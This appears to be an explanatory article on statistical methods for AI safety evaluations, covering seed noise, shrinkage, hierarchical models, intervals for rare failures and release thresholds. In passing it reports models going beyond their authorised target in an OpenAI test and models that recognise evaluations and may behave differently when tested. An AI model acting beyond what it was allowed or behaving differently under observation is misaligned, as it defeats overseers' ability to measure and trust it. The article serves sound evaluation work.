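A large effect can keep the same direction in every training run even when its size varies a lot. When Fraser and colleagues trained their models on two harmless datasets, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled varied by up to 9 points between seeds (from 73% to 82%), but every trained model fulfilled substantially more than the model it started from. A researcher who used only one seed would have been right that the training weakened refusals, but could have misjudged the size of the effect by several points.

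Smaller effects in the same experiment were less dependable. The Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the results for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have concluded the opposite. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers instead of human-written ones, its refusals changed much less. For one dataset, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled fell after one pass through the data but ended slightly above its starting level.

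Based on the noise figures from Chang and colleagues, if two recipes truly differ by 2 points and a researcher trains one model from each, the measured difference will have the wrong sign about a third of the time. If the recipes differ by 14 points, this will happen about twice in a thousand attempts.

Chang and colleagues predicted that changing the safety data would make their models refuse less often, but the models refused more often. The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% for one pretraining recipe, from 52% to 36% for another and from 52% to 38% for a third. The direction was the same each time, but the size of the drop varied from 14 to 24 percentage points.

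*ufakzeka-1* reports a similar contrast for its small Turkish model. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, which covers nearly the full range of scores for the last 14 checkpoints across every recipe tried. But new training data raised refusals of requests about chemical, biological and incendiary weapons from 34 to 64 out of 64, and this improvement held across seeds.

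In the Greek experiment, no accuracy difference between single training runs was larger than the 7.7-point gap between seeds. The language of the model's reasoning changed far more. Before training, the Qwen model did not reason mainly in Greek on any of 1,000 questions, but after training with each of the three seeds, its reasoning was typically entirely in Greek.

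## What to rank by and report when there are few runs

Suppose researchers train three models with an old recipe and three with a new one, using different seeds, and give all six the same four safety evaluations. Each evaluation measures how often a model does something harmful, and the new recipe has a higher average rate on all four. By the ordinary two-sample calculation, each difference in average rate has a standard error of √(2/3), or 0.82, times the standard deviation between seeds.

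| Evaluation | Difference in points | Standard deviation between seeds | Ordinary t | p-value (4 degrees of freedom) | t with pooled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.45 | 0.07 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.96 | 0.12 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.45 | 0.07 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.12 | 0.004 | 0.58 |

The one-point change ranks first by p-value and is the only significant result, while the six-point change ties with the three-point change. The last column replaces the four noise estimates with a single one, the square root of the average variance, which is 2.09 points. Because the t-statistics then share a denominator, they rank in the same order as the differences.

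Pooling assumes that all four evaluations are equally noisy, which is almost certainly false here. If each had a true standard deviation of 2.09 points, an estimate as low as the fourth evaluation's 0.2 would occur about once in 6,000 evaluations. The fourth evaluation may measure a behaviour so rare that its rate can't vary much. Its true standard deviation is probably between 0.12 and 0.57 points, and even at 0.57 the one-point rise would be about two standard errors from zero. The rise is probably real despite its pooled t-statistic of 0.58, though it is still the smallest of the four.

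*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Three small models were trained to write Nepali in Latin letters, with three seeds each. Llama 3.2 beat Qwen 2.5 by about 20 standard errors on how well it predicted the reference answers, because the scores hardly changed between seeds. But the two models' own text was about equally close to the reference answers, with average scores of 30.5 and 30.6 out of 100. Ranking the measures by t would have put the prediction measure first, even though Llama's advantage on it did not show in the text it wrote.

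With three runs, the true standard deviation may lie anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. Combining the scatter of two recipes, as in the table, narrows this range to 0.6–2.9 times the estimate if both recipes are equally noisy.

### Why the largest difference is usually too large

An evaluation can rank first because its true difference is large or because its error happened to be positive. Usually both contribute, so the top measured difference tends to be an overestimate.

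Suppose the new recipe had raised all four rates by 3.5 points, the average of the observed differences, and every difference had the pooled standard error of 1.71 points. Ranked from largest to smallest, the measured differences would on average be 5.3, 4.0, 3.0 and 1.7 points. These are close to the 6, 4, 3 and 1 in the example, even though the true changes are all equal. The largest difference is exaggerated more when there are more evaluations. Among 20 behaviours that had not changed, the largest apparent rise would average 3.2 points.

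Selecting results by a significance threshold also exaggerates effect sizes. With the same standard error, a measured difference must reach about 3.4 points to be significant, so a true two-point change is significant only if the experiment overstates it by at least two-thirds.

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each difference towards the average:

shrunken difference = average + w × (observed difference − average)

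w = true variance / (true variance + standard error²)

w is the reliability of that one difference. If the evaluations are equally noisy, the researchers can estimate the true variance by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance. The four differences have a variance of 4.33, of which noise accounts for 2.92. That leaves 1.41, so w is 1.41/4.33, or 0.33, and the researchers shrink each difference to a third of its original distance from the average.

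Using each evaluation's own noise estimate instead gives more weight to the more precise results. The average is then about 2.6 points, and the true differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4.

| Evaluation | Observed difference | Shrunken, equal noise | w, own noise | Shrunken, own noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.3 | 0.26 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
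| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The equal-noise version raises the fourth difference from 1 to 2.7 points, which is hard to believe for an evaluation whose scores vary so little. The other version doesn't change it but relies on noise estimates from six models. Both versions keep the differences in their observed order.

Shrinkage changes the order when a large difference comes from a very noisy test. If a small fifth test showed a rise of 7 points with a standard error of 8, it would rank first by raw difference. Shrinkage with the same average and spread would reduce the rise to 2.7 points, and the test would rank fourth of five.

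The shrinkage formula assumes that the true differences come from one bell-shaped distribution. If a recipe made one behaviour much worse and left the others alone, shrinkage would understate the change a safety evaluator most wants to find. A shrunken estimate is therefore better for setting priorities than for dismissing a result.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the average, the true spread and the individual results together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to evaluation data. In their simplest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. With "~" meaning "is a draw from", the core of the model for domain j (coding or reasoning) is

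number correct ~ Binomial(number of questions, pⱼ)

ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = aⱼ

aⱼ ~ Normal(m, σ)

The first line describes the chance variation in the number of right answers. The second converts the rate to log-odds, which can take any value, so the estimated rate always stays between 0% and 100%. The third links the domains. If σ is small, the domains must be alike and their estimates move towards each other, while if σ is large, each domain's estimate stays close to its own result.

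The analyst does not know m or σ, so they give each a prior, a distribution of values that are plausible before seeing the data. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values in proportion to how well they fit both the data and the priors. For each quantity, the analyst uses the narrowest range that holds 95% of the draws as the 95% credible interval.

The model estimated coding accuracy at 47% (interval 44% to 49%), reasoning accuracy at 84% (83% to 85%), and overall accuracy midway between them. Pooling all the questions would give 78%, because there were five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions.

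Priors can matter a great deal in a small test, though they hardly matter with thousands of questions. Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts σ below 0.2 with 95% probability. Suppose σ is 0.1 and a behaviour occurs in about half of 20 answers. The behaviour's own result then gets only 5% of the weight, and the average of the other behaviours gets the rest. If σ is 1, its own result gets 83%. The usual complaint is that priors are subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend checking what data the priors would predict before fitting the model.

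In a second example, Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. The t-statistics were similar on two benchmarks, 6.02 on DS-1000 and 5.18 on BoolQ. But the models' estimated accuracies differed by about 13 points on DS-1000 and only 5 on BoolQ, which has more than three times as many questions. The researchers count showing this contrast as an advantage of their method, although an ordinary confidence interval for each difference would have shown it too.

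These examples compare finished models. To compare recipes, an evaluator could add the training seeds to the model:

log-odds = baseline of the evaluation + shift (new recipe only) + seed effect

shift ~ Normal(average shift, τ)

seed effect ~ Normal(0, σₑ)

ln σₑ ~ Normal(typical value, spread)

The second line shrinks the differences between recipes. The last line shrinks the noise estimates, much as a moderated t-statistic does, so the fourth evaluation's estimated noise could remain lower than the others' without staying as low as 0.2. But with only four evaluations and six trained models, the data contain little information about τ or the spread of the noise, so the answer would depend heavily on the priors.

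Comparisons with simpler methods favour hierarchical models, with some caveats. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested four methods on question-answering benchmarks and on one that requires AI models to carry out tasks. On the task benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related class of models for the US standards agency NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They report that a model that suits the data gives accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimates their uncertainty more efficiently, but needs more assumptions.

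Analysts can test some of those assumptions by fitting both kinds of model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks, fitted one model that treated five tasks separately and another that linked them. The analysts chose the linked model after comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. They then reported a fold change, the success rate with AI help divided by the rate with only the internet.

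### Choosing what to investigate

To choose which changes deserve a closer look, an evaluator can apply a loose filter for noise and then rank the remaining changes by shrunken difference. The MAQC analysts recommended a similar rule, but their p-value cutoff of 0.05 is too strict for three seeds. In the example, it would remove the three largest changes and leave only the one-point rise. If a recipe truly raised a rate by 6 points and the true standard deviation between seeds was 3 points, the difference would be significant in slightly less than half of experiments this size.

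A cutoff of 0.2 would keep all four changes, and ranking by the shrunken differences would put the six-point rise first. This cutoff would also produce more false leads, about one for every five unchanged behaviours. That is acceptable when the next step is only to train more seeds or read the models' answers.

For rare behaviours, an evaluator can calculate the probability that the rate rose at all. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) starts from a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x occurrences in n trials, the probability distribution for the rate is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). In the earlier example, a rare behaviour went from one occurrence in 500 answers to four. The p-value was 0.37, but by this calculation the probability that the rate rose is about 89%. That probability would be lower if the prior gave special weight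 to no change, but a serious behaviour with those counts would still merit more testing.

### Deciding whether a checkpoint is safe to release

A release decision needs a limit on harm, which the developer should set before seeing the results. For example, the developer might adopt the new recipe only if no harmful behaviour rises by more than 5 points.

| Evaluation | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Significant at 0.05? | Rise above 5 points excluded? |
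|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −0.8 to 12.8 | No | No |
| 2 | 4 | −1.7 to 9.7 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | No | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the four changes is significant, and it is also the only one that clearly stays within the limit. Any of the other three could be larger than 5 points. A developer who read "no significant increase" as "safe" would count those three evaluations as passed, when they should delay the decision.

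These intervals are for the recipe, whereas the interval for a single finished checkpoint comes from its answers alone. Luettgau and colleagues discuss a safety threshold of 25% and ask whether an observed rate of 24.9% is harmless when 25.1% is risky. With 1,000 independent trials, the interval for 24.9% runs from 22.2% to 27.6%, so neither result would show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. If the observed rate were 20%, about 250 trials would be enough to put the whole interval below the threshold.

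Their own test for equivalence is unsafe for this purpose. They call two models equivalent when the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. If an old checkpoint misbehaves in 300 of 1,000 trials and a new one in 3 of 10, the intervals are roughly 27% to 33% and 11% to 61%. The checkpoints would count as equivalent under this rule, although the new one could misbehave twice as often. Fixing a margin in advance avoids this error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares two ways of combining human and AI judgments, uses a margin of one percentage point in either direction. With such a margin, an evaluator could claim equivalence only if the interval for the difference lay inside it.

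### No occurrences and small tests

If a harmful act has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After no occurrences in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million similar conversations. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, an evaluator would need 300,000 trials without an occurrence.

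OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Twenty runs of each model would show that the rate had fallen, but the upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's rate would still be 14%. A thousand runs would lower that bound to 0.3%.

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when there are no occurrences, because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate and so gives an interval from 0% to 0%. It also does badly with small counts. For one occurrence in 20 trials, it gives −5% to 15%, while the Wilson interval, a 1927 method that avoids impossible values, gives 1% to 24%. The upper end matters most in a safety test, and the usual formula puts it much too low.

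Bowyer and colleagues measured such failures on 80,000 simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed answers, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and intervals from the Beta distribution contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every test size.

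Arawjo ran simulations for tests with 15 to 100 items and agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the Wilson and bootstrap intervals. When two models answered the same yes-or-no items, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired answers instead, but Arawjo found that a simpler interval by Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases, and that the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

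None of these intervals accounts for a biased judge. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of the answers and using the judge's errors on that sample to correct the rest. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 1,000 answers. People label a random 100 of them, and on those the judge flags 14% and the people flag 9%. The simplest correction subtracts the 5-point excess from 12% to give 7%. The interval gets wider because the excess is also an estimate. Without such a correction, the risk of a false positive on five-point ratings was highest when the judge's agreement with people scored between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

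### Screening many checkpoints with p-values

P-values help control false alarms. A team that tests 50 new checkpoints on 20 behaviours makes 1,000 comparisons. If it investigates every difference of at least 3 points, the number of false alarms depends on the size of each test. When the standard error is 3.1 points, an unchanged behaviour shows a difference that large a third of the time. When it is 1 point, this happens about three times in a thousand. A p-value threshold gives both tests the same false-alarm rate.

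At a threshold of 0.05, the team would still get about 50 false alarms if nothing had changed. The software by Chandrahas offers two corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the four-evaluation example, the smallest p-value, 0.004, is below 0.0125, but the next, 0.07, is well above 0.017. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, which suits a team that can follow up some false leads.

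Another rule, which *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends, is to report a difference only when two models' intervals do not overlap. With 95% intervals, this is stricter than the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, because intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006 for two independent results of equal precision. The paper also suggests sampling answers until each interval reaches a width chosen in advance, which is useful for planning a release test. Stopping at a set width does not favour either conclusion in the way that stopping as soon as a result becomes significant would, so it produces fewer false alarms.

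Kübler and colleagues make the strongest case for p-values in screening. With a paired test, they could attribute a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 points to real damage. They criticise earlier work for treating falls of up to 2% as negligible without calculating their uncertainty.

Their analysis also shows a weakness of ranking by difference. Questions on which two versions agree do not affect the z-statistic in McNemar's test, but they shrink the difference in percentage points. In the earlier example, accuracy fell by 0.79 points over all the questions, but the fall would be 8.7 points over only the 2,283 on which the two versions disagreed, with the same z of 4.2. A benchmark with many questions that no longer separate the models can therefore make a change look small. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing such questions from tests for damage, and they cut one benchmark almost in half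 while keeping most of its informative questions.

### What evaluators report

Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey that Arawjo cites. Pant and colleagues publish two intervals for each difference. One comes from resampling the 1,000 test items with the trained models fixed, and the other from the variation between seeds with the test fixed. For the 0.1-point difference between Llama and Qwen, the first interval runs from −0.5 to 0.3 and the second from −2.1 to 1.9, which is five times as wide. Pant and colleagues do not interpret a difference when both intervals include zero.

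They also disclose that they replaced one training run with another that used the same seed, because the first run's error on held-out data jumped almost fivefold before recovering. They say they wrote the exclusion rule after seeing the failed run's test scores. With only three seeds, leaving out one bad run can make a recipe look much steadier than it is.

The choice of tasks can matter more than either source of noise. Sälevä and colleagues tested four models on answering questions in several languages. The models' scores had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between languages, while resampling the questions and answers within a language gave standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.5 points on average.

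System cards, the documents that developers publish about the safety of new models, sometimes state these limits. In a September 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The update says readers should weigh that absence alongside evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. The 3/n bound has the same limitation because it applies only to situations like those in the test. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could fail more often in use than the bound indicates.

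Anthropic also gives its overall judgment in words. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. No single rate could express a judgment that draws on many kinds of evidence. Reporting the number of trials and occurrences for each test behind that judgment would let readers calculate an upper bound on the rate.
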